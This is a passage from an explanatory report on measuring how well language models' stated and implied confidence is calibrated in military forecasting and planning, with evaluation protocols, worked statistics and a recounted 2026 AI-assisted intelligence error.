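| o3, OpenAI | none obtained | Michael and colleagues |
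| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI | only with reasoning off | Kensho |
| OpenAI reasoning models, Azure | unsupported in mid-2025 | Microsoft |
| DeepSeek models | none usable | Michael and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1, evaluator's own hardware | available | Michael and colleagues |

These entries can go out of date with any software update, and they may not apply to a government-hosted copy of the same model. Anthropic's API, Amazon's cloud and Google's own interface need separate checks. The quickest check is to send one request to the system that military users will have, at its usual reasoning effort, and record whether it returns probabilities or an error.

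An evaluator who switches off GPT-5.2's reasoning to obtain a confidence figure is measuring a different configuration from the one a planner uses, and the two may be calibrated differently.

### Stated confidence and the hard-easy effect

An evaluator can obtain stated confidence from any service that returns text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) argued for this method, finding that preference-trained models were often better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. Preference training can make the two measures diverge. One of the paper's prompts, now widely used, asks for the model's $k$ best guesses and the probability that each is correct, which forces the model to consider alternatives. The models it tested have long since been replaced, but the method has become standard because so many providers withhold token probabilities.

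The recent evidence is less reassuring. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, but its confidence averaged 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, o3 was right 98% of the time, and its confidence averaged 76%.

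Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It arises when confidence changes too little with difficulty. If a forecaster's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 55% on hard ones, while their confidence falls only from 88% to 75%, they are underconfident by 7 points on easy questions and overconfident by 20 on hard ones.

An evaluator who labels questions "hard" because the model got them wrong can produce a false hard-easy effect, since bad luck then counts as difficulty. Michael and colleagues avoided this with a test called LifeEval. Each model guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. The models were overconfident with a one-year margin, stating 34.2% on average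 when the true figure was 9.6%, and underconfident with a 20-year margin, stating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. Some models had clearly memorized the life tables, but the hard-easy effect remained after the researchers removed every answer that showed signs of memorization.

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence on the questions that matter most to military users. Evaluators should therefore sort questions by difficulty before giving them to the model, for instance by how much human forecasters disagree, and report calibration for each group. By contrast, the intelligence analysts Mandel and Barnes studied were more underconfident on harder questions.

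Stated confidence is also imprecise. In LifeEval, 91% of the figures from the models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models. A model that answers only in multiples of 5% cannot express the difference between a 1% and a 3% chance of attack.

### Asking for confidence separately from the answer

A model may not reliably rate an answer it has just argued for. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used separate prompts to ask a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without answering them, and to ask for the answers. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels, from high school to PhD. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the nine subject-level combinations.

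| Method | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Three repeated answers | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Probability of the first token | 16.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Confidence asked for separately | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the paper's subject-by-subject results because its column of averages swaps Claude's figures with GPT-4o's. The paper therefore reports that separating the tasks reduced GPT-4o's calibration error by 58%, but that figure is Claude's. GPT-4o's error fell by 43%, which is still a large reduction.

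The improvement came from the difficult questions. In PhD-level chemistry, GPT-4o's error fell from 48.5 points to 16.1. In college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, its error rose from 1.4 to 17.1. Asking separately seems to lower confidence at every difficulty level, which improves calibration only where a model is overconfident and worsens it elsewhere. The method also produces one figure for ten questions, so a commander cannot use it to decide which of ten forecasts to distrust. An evaluator could adapt it by asking, before each forecast, how likely the model's forecast is to fall on the correct side of 50%, but Xu and colleagues did not test that version.

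Llama's token probabilities did much better here than its ordinary stated confidence, contrary to the pattern in the preregistered study. Xu and colleagues read the first token of the answer, before any written reasoning could bias it. Neither measure is always better, so evaluators have to repeat the comparison for each model and prompt.

### What agreement across repeated answers measures

When an API returns no token probabilities, the evaluator can send the same question in 20 new sessions and count the answers. Suppose 14 of the 20 are "Yes". The agreement rate is $\hat p = 14/20 = 70\%$. Twenty answers are a small sample of what the model might have written, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the uncertainty. With $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% coverage, it is

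$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} = 0.668 \pm 0.187$$

or about 48% to 85%. If the same rate held over 200 answers, the interval would shrink to between 63% and 76%. Even 20 identical answers out of 20 are compatible with a model that would answer differently 16% of the time.

The interval describes how often the model would write "Yes" if the evaluator kept asking, not the chance that the battalions will move. The 20 answers are not independent evidence about the battalions, because they all come from one model. If the model's training data or the reports in the prompt contain a false account of the brigade's position, all 20 answers will rely on it, and collecting more will only measure the same mistake more precisely.

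Agreement can also differ from the probability when the model makes no mistake. A forecaster who consistently puts the chance of withdrawal at 70% and has to answer yes or no will say "Yes" all 20 times, so agreement will be 100%. For forecasts, it is therefore better to ask for a percentage each time and report the average and the spread. A wide spread means that an officer who asks only once could get a figure far from the average.

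Temperature affects agreement too. For a one-token answer with only two options, a temperature of $T$ changes the chance of "Yes" from $p$ to

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If $p$ is 70% at a temperature of 1, it becomes 84% at 0.5 and 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, agreement approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right. This may be one reason repeated answers did so badly in Xu and colleagues' comparison. They took only three samples and report a temperature of zero for their models. If that setting also applied to the repeated answers, those answers hardly varied.

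Repeated sampling has one advantage over token probabilities with reasoning models. Suppose a model answers the same question 20 times, its reasoning ends in "Yes" 14 times and "No" 6 times, and each final token has a probability of 99%. The token probabilities make every answer look certain, but the disagreement between answers shows that the conclusion depends on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

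### Does more reasoning help?

Many services let the user choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Research on whether more reasoning improves calibration appears contradictory, partly because the experiments compare different things.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the difference. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246). The paper's tables give identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a copying error and would affect six of the 36 settings, but most of the evidence still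 favors reasoning.

More often, a planner has to choose how much effort to request from a model that already reasons. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, it barely raised accuracy and made calibration worse. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, accuracy is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

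More reasoning therefore seems to help when the model can work out the answer from the information it has, but to inflate its confidence when it lacks a fact it needs. Questions such as whether an adversary has secretly moved a brigade often depend on a fact the model lacks.

In the most recent test, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, each with a 95% interval. Two models without extended reasoning served as controls. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort widened the intervals, but not enough to significantly increase how often they contained the true value.

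Two papers that link longer reasoning to overconfidence add little. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as its reasoning budget grew. But its task was to guess the confidence labels that experts had attached to statements about climate and cancer, which are closer to analytic confidence than to the model's chance of being right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) claims that long reasoning makes models overconfident, based on 47 trick questions and budget results for one small model. But that model's calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports overconfidence above 0.25 at every budget, which is impossible with a calibration error of 0.015, because the average gap between confidence and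 accuracy across groups of answers cannot be smaller than the overall gap. KalshiBench also claims that reasoning ruined GPT-5.2's calibration, but that result may come from the way it was scored.

Prompting the model to criticize its reasoning has mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a new session of the same model and asked it to find flaws, then give a new confidence figure. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking reasoning models to think step by step or to offer several guesses made little difference, although asking for several guesses had greatly helped the older Claude 3 Sonnet.

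### When the final number contradicts the analysis

A planner who reads only the probability may miss a better estimate in the text above it. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four cases from FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents. Expert forecasters had reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

The clearest contradiction came when the agent forecast whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York City's 2025 mayoral election. It noted that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and forecast a 25% chance of exceeding 1.3 million, but turnout exceeded 2 million. An unstable ratio is a reason to move toward 50%, but not to make the opposite outcome three times as likely.

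Two of the other cases are closer to intelligence work. When asked whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, the agent said this could happen if the United States sponsored a resolution endorsing its own peace plan, as it had done before. It gave this an 8% chance, and the Council adopted such a resolution on November 17. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact by the end of 2025, even though it had written that escalation creates pressure for diplomacy. Trump called Maduro on November 21. These cases are weaker evidence of a contradiction, because the agent could describe how something might happen without thinking it likely.

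In the last case the agent was overconfident. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. It wrote seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election result that could reverse the trend. The peso lost about 5%. Since all four cases come from a review of the agent's worst forecasts, they cannot show how often such contradictions occur.

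Sometimes the cause is clerical. In another project, FutureSearch found eight revised forecasts in which a model reasoned its way to one number but recorded a different one, nearly always the first digit of the right one. A 70% recorded as 7% would look like a serious forecasting error. Evaluators can catch both problems by giving the analysis, without the final number, to a reader who writes down the probability it supports, and then examining any large gap between that probability and the recorded one.

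### A protocol for comparing the measures

The evaluator should settle these steps before any outcomes are known.

1. Fix and record the exact model version, host, system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every question), temperature, reasoning effort, tools and date. Use a dated version if the provider offers one, because a general name such as "latest" can point to a new model overnight.
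2. Write four versions of each question: two different wordings, each asking whether the event will happen and whether it will not. Subtract the answers to the negative versions from 100%.
3. Ask for the probability five times per version, in new sessions, at the settings that military users will have. This gives 20 stated probabilities.
4. In separate sessions, ask for a yes or no 20 times, and collect token probabilities if the service returns them.
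5. Count every refusal, empty response and malformed answer.
6. Choose one measure as the main result, then publish all of them.

The fifth step matters more than it may seem. In Hobor and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions when limited to 2,000 tokens, because it used them all on reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro looked more accurate at low effort than at high effort, but at low effort it failed to answer 21.5% of the questions, and those it did answer tended to be the easier ones.

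Repetition is necessary even when the settings are fixed. Kensho's results changed between runs although the researchers had set the same random seed, a number that is supposed to make outputs repeatable. For the brigade question, the final record might look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Token probability of "Yes", reasoning off | 78% |
| Average stated probability, asked whether the battalions will be north | 78% |
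| Average stated probability, asked whether they will not, subtracted from 100% | 66% |
| Range of all 20 stated probabilities | 55% to 90% |
| "Yes" answers | 14 of 20 |
| Unusable answers | 2 of 42 attempts |

A commander who needs a 70% chance would move after one wording of the question and wait after the other. An evaluator who asked only once would have missed this. Over 100 questions, the protocol takes about 4,000 calls per model, or twice that to compare two levels of reasoning effort. More effort does not guarantee better answers. *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports that on about 150 web research tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% at low effort to 48.1% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 53.1% to 55.0%. Differences that small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume the most expensive setting is the best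 calibrated.

### What to request from the vendor

A government buyer can ask for more than the public API provides, ideally in the contract. One obvious request is token probabilities for at least 20 alternatives per position, with reasoning switched on. The buyer should also ask for dated model versions that stay available throughout an evaluation, and for notice before the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or the default reasoning effort. Without these, an evaluator who finds worse calibration in June than in March cannot tell whether the model changed or the questions got harder.

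The model's full written reasoning is also worth requesting. If a summary of the reasoning contradicts the final probability, an evaluator who has only the summary cannot tell whether the contradiction was in the original reasoning or was introduced by summarizing it. Some services return only a summary, and Microsoft restricted access even to that for o3 and o4-mini on Azure.

Finally, the buyer should ask for the vendor's question-by-question calibration results, including the prompts and the unusable answers. An average calibration error would not show whether underconfidence on easy questions had offset overconfidence on hard ones in the overall confidence figure. If the vendor refuses, the evaluator can still score the model's stated probabilities against outcomes, but won't know why they are wrong or whether they will be wrong in the same way after the next update.

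## Measuring the confidence implied in courses of action and running estimates

A staff officer who asks a model for a course of action usually gets several paragraphs, a timetable and a recommendation, but no percentages. Readers still form an impression of how much confidence the plan conveys, and they act on it. To test that impression, an evaluator has to express it in numbers.

Staff products leave out probabilities because subordinate units need a time and a place, and because planners have to assume some things in order to plan at all. Once planners assume that a bridge will hold, the rest of the plan depends on that assumption, but they may never state how likely the bridge is to hold.

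A plan can convey certainty even when it states no confidence level. A flat assertion, such as "The 12th Brigade has no reserves nearby", reads as fact. An exact figure, such as "The crossing will take 6 hours", suggests that somebody calculated it. A ranked recommendation hides how close the scores were, since a staff would recommend the first of two plans whether they scored 14 and 13 or 14 and 5. The standard format adds to the effect because readers have seen it on many documents that experienced people checked. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by intelligence practitioners, argues that a finished product flattens the judgments behind it and usually omits the alternative hypotheses and doubts about sources.

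A polished estimate from a human staff is some evidence that people spent hours on it. A model can produce the same polish in seconds, so readers can no longer infer much from the format about the work behind an estimate.

### The Chinese ship report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen of CNN revealed in September that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI.

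The Special Operations Command analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's story. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

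The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake. The military then called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

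Four unnamed sources told CNN the story, and the retellings differ on details. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) attributes the account of the boarding party and the aircraft to two of the four, while Ynetnews attributes it to all of them. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the error, whereas *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) credits officials. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, but a defense official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but the retellings describe no other case.

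For calibration, the most important gap in the published accounts is that they do not show how much confidence the model expressed. The chatbot may have stated flatly that the cargo was nuclear, which would be a confident error by the model. It may instead have called this one possibility among several, and the second use of AI may have dropped the qualification, in which case the rewriting added the implied confidence. Or the report may have kept the qualification and its readers may have overlooked it, which would be excess trust on their part. Schuler writes that the familiar format "apparently" made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, which is plausible but only an inference.

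An evaluator can test whether a model adds confidence when it rewrites findings, without knowing whether the findings are true. The evaluator could give the model 100 hedged findings and ask it to turn each into a standard report. One group of readers would then judge how likely each claim sounds in the original, and another group would do the same for the reports. If the average is 55% for the originals and 75% for the reports, the rewriting has added 20 percentage points of confidence without any new evidence. The evaluator can also count how many reports omit the original's estimative term.

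### How readers respond to confident wording

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how much an AI's wording alone persuades people to rely on it. Bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with the first words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", but without the answer. They chose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the AI 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

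People relied even more on answers with a plain opening, such as "The answer is", than on answers with an emphatic one. This matters for military use because staff products consist largely of plain statements. Deleting words like "certainly" and "definitely" from a model's output would therefore do little to reduce implied confidence, and might increase it.

Adding hedges also works better in some languages than in others. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A headquarters that shares a model's estimates with Japanese allies should test the Japanese version on Japanese readers.

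Whether people relied too much on the confident answers depends on how often those answers were right. Rathi and colleagues had the models answer multiple-choice exam questions and found that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were wrong 11% of the time, so relying on two-thirds of them does not seem reckless. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 38% of the time when it used strong wording. Its accuracy was about the same whatever wording it used, so readers could not use the wording to judge which answers were right.

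The researchers multiplied the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate how often a person would accept a strongly worded wrong answer from the model. For GPT-4o the result was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. This was necessarily true in the experiment, because participants never saw the answers. Analysts might accept fewer wrong answers than this estimate suggests, because experienced ones can sometimes recognize an absurd claim. They might also accept more, because they often can't look up facts such as the size of an enemy's reserves, whereas participants could always look the answer up.

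### A procedure for scoring implied confidence

The evaluator should begin with products the model wrote in response to ordinary staff requests, in the usual format. Asking for probabilities at this stage could change the wording being tested.

1. Split each product into checkable claims, each with a deadline and rules for deciding whether it came true. Two people should do this separately and compare their lists.
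2. Show the complete product to independent readers who do not know the outcomes. For each claim, ask: "Judging only by this document, how likely does its writer think this is?" This wording matters, because readers who know the subject may have a different opinion of their own.
3. In a new session, give the model the same background material and ask for a probability for each claim.
4. Have people who have seen neither set of probabilities decide which claims came true.
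5. Compare the readers' probabilities with the outcomes, using the same scores as for any other forecast.

Part of a river-crossing plan might yield these claims:

| Sentence in the plan | Claim to check | Readers' average |
|---|---|---|
| "The northern ford is passable." | The water is less than 1.2 meters deep at 04:00 on March 14 | 93% |
| "The crossing will take 6 hours." | The last vehicle is across by 10:00 | 84% |
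| "The enemy has no reserves nearby." | No fresh enemy battalion reaches the ford by 18:00 | 88% |
| "Secure the far bank." | None, because this is an order | |
| "We recommend course of action 1." | If the force crosses here, it holds the far bank at 18:00 on March 15 | 81% |

The evaluator should concentrate on claims that the recommendation depends on. A plan may also get incidental facts right, such as the time of sunset or the length of a bridge, and counting enough of these would make a bad planner look accurate.

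The third step allows the evaluator to locate the source of any overconfidence. Suppose that readers assign an average of 88% to 200 claims, that the model gives them 74% when asked directly, and that 70% come true. Then

$$\underbrace{88-70}_{\text{implied overconfidence}} = \underbrace{(88-74)}_{\text{added by the writing}} + \underbrace{(74-70)}_{\text{in the model's estimates}}$$

so 14 of the 18 points come from the way the model writes. Better estimates would barely help this model's readers. Printing the model's own probabilities beside the claims might help them a good deal.

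Readers will disagree about what a sentence implies. The multilingual study had three raters per language score how certain each of GPT-4o's phrases sounded, then sorted the scores into weak, moderate and strong. Agreement ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These raters had passed a qualifying test, so untrained readers might agree less. If individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 points, averaging 5 readers gives a standard error of about 7 points, and averaging 20 reduces it to about 3.

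Averaging gives a steadier figure but conceals a real cost, because every commander is a single reader. Let $p_r$ be the probability that reader $r$ takes from the text, $\bar p$ the average over all $R$ readers, and $o$ the outcome. Then

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_r (p_r-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{R}\sum_r (p_r-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is the variance between readers. If their readings have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it adds about 0.02 to the typical reader's Brier score, even if the average reading is perfectly calibrated. Evaluators should report this term separately, since it measures how much ambiguous writing worsens the score.

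Large evaluations will need more readings than people can supply. Rathi and colleagues trained small models to imitate individual raters. The models matched held-out labels 78% of the time, compared with about 84% for a human. Evaluators could train similar models, as long as people keep checking a sample in the format being tested.

### When a plan needs everything to go right

A plan usually depends on several conditions at once. If it needs five independent conditions, each 85% likely, the chance of meeting them all is

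$$0.85^5 \approx 44\%$$

Each condition is "very likely" on the American scale, yet the plan is more likely to fail than succeed. For the whole plan to have an 85% chance of success, each condition would need a probability of about 97%.

Reviewing the conditions one at a time can make such a plan look better than it is. On average 4.25 of the five will hold, and there is an 84% chance that at least four will. A staff that checks its planning assumptions afterward will therefore usually find that most were sound, even though the plan required all five.

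The error grows when a plan asserts its conditions without giving probabilities. If readers then take each condition to be 95% likely, they should expect the plan to succeed 77% of the time, when the true figure is 44%. Moderate overconfidence also compounds across conditions. If the conditions that the model rates as 85% likely hold only 75% of the time, the plan's chance of success falls from 44% to 24%.

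These figures assume that the conditions are independent, but real conditions are often related. Heavy rain can flood the ford, delay the fuel trucks and ground the helicopters. When failures tend to occur together, there are more days on which nothing goes wrong. If all five conditions always hold or fail together, the plan has an 85% chance of success. If no two ever fail on the same day, the chance is $1 - 5 \times 0.15 = 25\%$. An evaluator who knows only the separate probabilities therefore can't narrow the plan's chance any further than between 25% and 85%.

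The same arithmetic can test a plan's estimates without outcome data. Readers of the river-crossing plan gave 93%, 84% and 88% to its three conditions and 81% to the plan as a whole. A plan can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely condition it requires, and 81% is just under the 84% given to the crossing time. But if the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 69%, and that leaves out what the enemy might do on the far bank. The evaluator can ask the model for the chance that all three hold. If the model also gives 81%, the evaluator should ask it to explain which conditions are related.

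### Plans that nobody carries out

Commanders choose only one course of action and may change even that one within hours, so most are never carried out and have no outcome. Evaluators can still score much of what the rejected ones contain.

Intermediate predictions are the most useful because they cover events that depend little or not at all on which plan the commander picks, such as the depth of a river at 04:00, the arrival of a fuel convoy that is coming under any plan, or the position of an enemy battalion before the attack. An evaluator can therefore score such predictions from every course of action, including the rejected ones.

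It is better to score the condition that a rejected plan depended on than the plan itself. If the river was in flood on March 14, the plan to cross at the northern ford would have failed, even though nobody tried it. But if the ford was passable, nobody knows whether the crossing would have succeeded. An evaluator who counts the certain failures and drops the unknown cases will record only failures, and so overstate the model's overconfidence.

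Field exercises can show how whole plans turn out, and a computer simulation can run each plan hundreds of times. But a simulation tests the language model against the simulator's assumptions, so a model that learns those assumptions could be calibrated in the simulator and overconfident in the field. In a live exercise, the evaluator should record the result before the controllers restore any destroyed units, which they may do so that training can continue.

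Evaluators can test a model on historical operations, which involved real enemies and have known outcomes. The evaluator gives the model what one side's staff knew on the eve of an operation, asks for a course of action, and scores the predictions that can be checked against what happened. A famous battle is useless if the model recognizes it. Changing names, dates and map coordinates helps, and the evaluator can ask the model afterward to name the battle and discard the cases it identifies correctly. The model is less likely to recognize obscure operations, but their records are thinner. In every case, someone still has to judge how closely the model's plan resembled the one that commanders carried out.

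Some benchmarks of military decision-making, like the CSIS one, record choices without probabilities, so they can't measure calibration. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarizes a study of military and diplomatic decisions by Rivera and colleagues (2024) as observing that overconfident models may persist in aggression because they overrate their chances of victory. To measure calibration, a test of courses of action would have to record the model's stated or implied chance of success along with its choices, and compare that chance with how often the plans worked.

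### Times, distances and supplies

Exact quantities in a plan are almost certain to be wrong. A crossing planned to take 6 hours might take 5 hours and 40 minutes, or 9 hours. Planners therefore need to know how wide a range to allow, so the evaluator asks the model for an interval with, say, a 90% chance of containing the true figure. Over many such questions, about 90% of the intervals should contain the true figure. The proportion that actually do is called the coverage.

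*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark that tests coverage on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Several modern models fell short of the coverage they claimed. Their coverage tended to level off well below the target, so asking for a higher confidence level raised it little. Hobor and colleagues found a similar shortfall in 95% intervals for health, personality and job statistics.

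The paper offers truncated beliefs as an explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model considers only the middle 70% of the values its evidence allows. When it builds an interval to hold a fraction $L$ of the values it considers, the interval holds only $0.7L$ of the values the evidence allows. Its 90% intervals will contain the truth 63% of the time and its 99% intervals 69%. Coverage never exceeds 70%, however much confidence the evaluator requests. A logistics officer who asks such a model for a "99% safe" fuel reserve gets hardly more protection than from a "90% safe" one.

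Coverage alone is easy to manipulate, since a model could answer "between one minute and one year" every time. FermiEval therefore also uses an interval score that takes width into account. The standard version, for an interval from $l$ to $u$ with target coverage $1-\alpha$ and a true value $x$, is

$$\text{score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. If a crossing takes 9 hours, a 90% interval of 4 to 10 hours scores 6, which is its width. An interval of 5 to 7 hours scores $2 + 20 \times 2 = 42$, because it is 2 hours wide and misses by 2 hours. Had the crossing taken 6 hours, the narrow interval would have scored 2 and the wide one 6. The score rewards a narrow interval only when the model knows enough to justify it. The paper also uses a method called conformal prediction to widen the intervals by an amount learned from past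 errors and bring coverage up to the target.

Fermi problems are harder than some military estimates. Quartermasters have consumption tables for fuel and ammunition, and a model with access to these tables should do better than one that is guessing. Estimating how long an operation will take under fire is closer to a Fermi problem.

A plan that relies on several single estimates can also be unreliable even when each estimate is sound. Suppose three columns must all reach an assembly area before an attack, and a model estimates for each the time that it is equally likely to beat or miss. If all three estimates are 6 hours and the staff sets the attack for then, the chance that every column is there on time is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, assuming their delays are independent. Evaluators should therefore ask for the time by which all the columns will have arrived with 90% probability, because the staff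 needs that figure to schedule the attack.

### Confidence in the face of an opponent

The success of a course of action depends on an enemy who is also planning. Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate one another to test how they judge their chances against an opponent. Each of the 60 debates had three rounds, and after each speech both models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished by rating their own chance of winning at 75% or higher.

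The ratings show overconfidence regardless of who won the debates. One side wins and the other loses, so the average chance of winning has to be 50%, but the average final rating was 33 points higher. The models' unequal abilities can't explain this, because the pattern persisted when each model debated a copy of itself. In those debates, confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%.

A weakness of the study is that its prompts called the ratings "bets" and encouraged the models to think of them as dollar amounts. A sensible bettor with a 60% chance of winning at even odds might stake more than $60 of every $100. But when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the opening bets averaged 50.0, which suggests that most of the models treated them as probabilities. The average still rose to 57.1 by the end.

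People are also overconfident, but less so. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. The students' estimates varied far more than the models', perhaps because the students took more account of the opponent or the topic. Prasad and Nguyen tested models from early 2025 or before and found no sign that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones.

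Military evaluators can borrow this design. They ask a model for a course of action for the friendly side of a scenario, then for the enemy's side in a new session. The two sides' objectives must be mutually exclusive, such as holding the same ford at 18:00 on March 15. If readers infer an 80% chance of success from one plan and 75% from the other, the total is 155%, which is at least 55 points too high. One such pair proves little, because each session may include secret information that the other lacks, as with real staffs. Over many scenarios, however, the probabilities should average no more than 50% across both sides. The test doesn't require anyone to carry out the plans, so evaluators can run it as soon as a new model arrives.

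### Whether a running estimate changes when it should

A running estimate is useful only if it changes with the situation. Suppose a model starts with an 80% chance that the 12th Brigade will withdraw, which is odds of 4 to 1. Three independent reports then suggest that it is staying, and each halves the odds:

$$4 \;\to\; 2 \;\to\; 1 \;\to\; 0.5$$

If the probability that a brigade will withdraw falls to 67%, then 50%, then 33% as reports come in, and the third update still reads "The brigade is expected to withdraw", the model has failed to revise its estimate, even if the text includes every report.

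The debates suggest that models are prone to this failure when defending a position, since their confidence rose after they read the other side's arguments. But in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, models gave too little weight to their previous beliefs, and Prasad and Nguyen cite earlier research in which persuasive dialogue led models to abandon correct beliefs. Models may hold too firmly to positions they have been told to argue and abandon others too easily. None of these experiments used running estimates, so an evaluator should test for both errors.

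A simple test gives a model the same evidence in two separate sessions. In the first, the model writes an estimate on Monday and updates it daily as reports arrive. In the second, a fresh copy of the model receives the whole week's dated reports on Friday and writes an estimate from scratch. Any consistent difference between the Friday estimates comes from the earlier drafts or from the way the reports arrived. If readers infer an 80% chance of withdrawal from the updated estimate and 45% from the fresh one, the model in the first session probably revised its Monday estimate too little. The evaluator should also run scenarios in which the early reports point the other way, because a model that favors withdrawal regardless of the order of reports would otherwise look like one that is slow to revise.

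A running estimate may be out of date even when the model's judgment is current. A model that edits yesterday's document can add a new paragraph at the end and leave the old assessment at the top, where a busy commander will read it. Evaluators can catch this by listing the sentences the model carried over unchanged and counting how many the latest reports contradict. They should also ask the model for a probability in a separate session. If the model gives 35% while readers of the document infer 75%, the model has revised its judgment without updating the document to match.

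Over many estimates, the evaluator can look for drift as well. A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, because anyone who expects tomorrow's probability to be higher has a reason to raise today's. In symbols, if $p_t$ is today's probability and the expectation uses everything known today,

$$\mathrm{E}[\,p_{t+1}\,] = p_t$$

The confidence implied in a single estimate can rise all week for good reason. But if the implied chance of success rises by 10 points between the first and last drafts of most plans, as confidence did in the debates, the staff is becoming more confident simply by continuing to write. An evaluator can measure this drift by keeping every draft, removing the dates, and having readers score the implied chance of success in random order.

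## Checking what preference training and defense fine-tuning did to calibration

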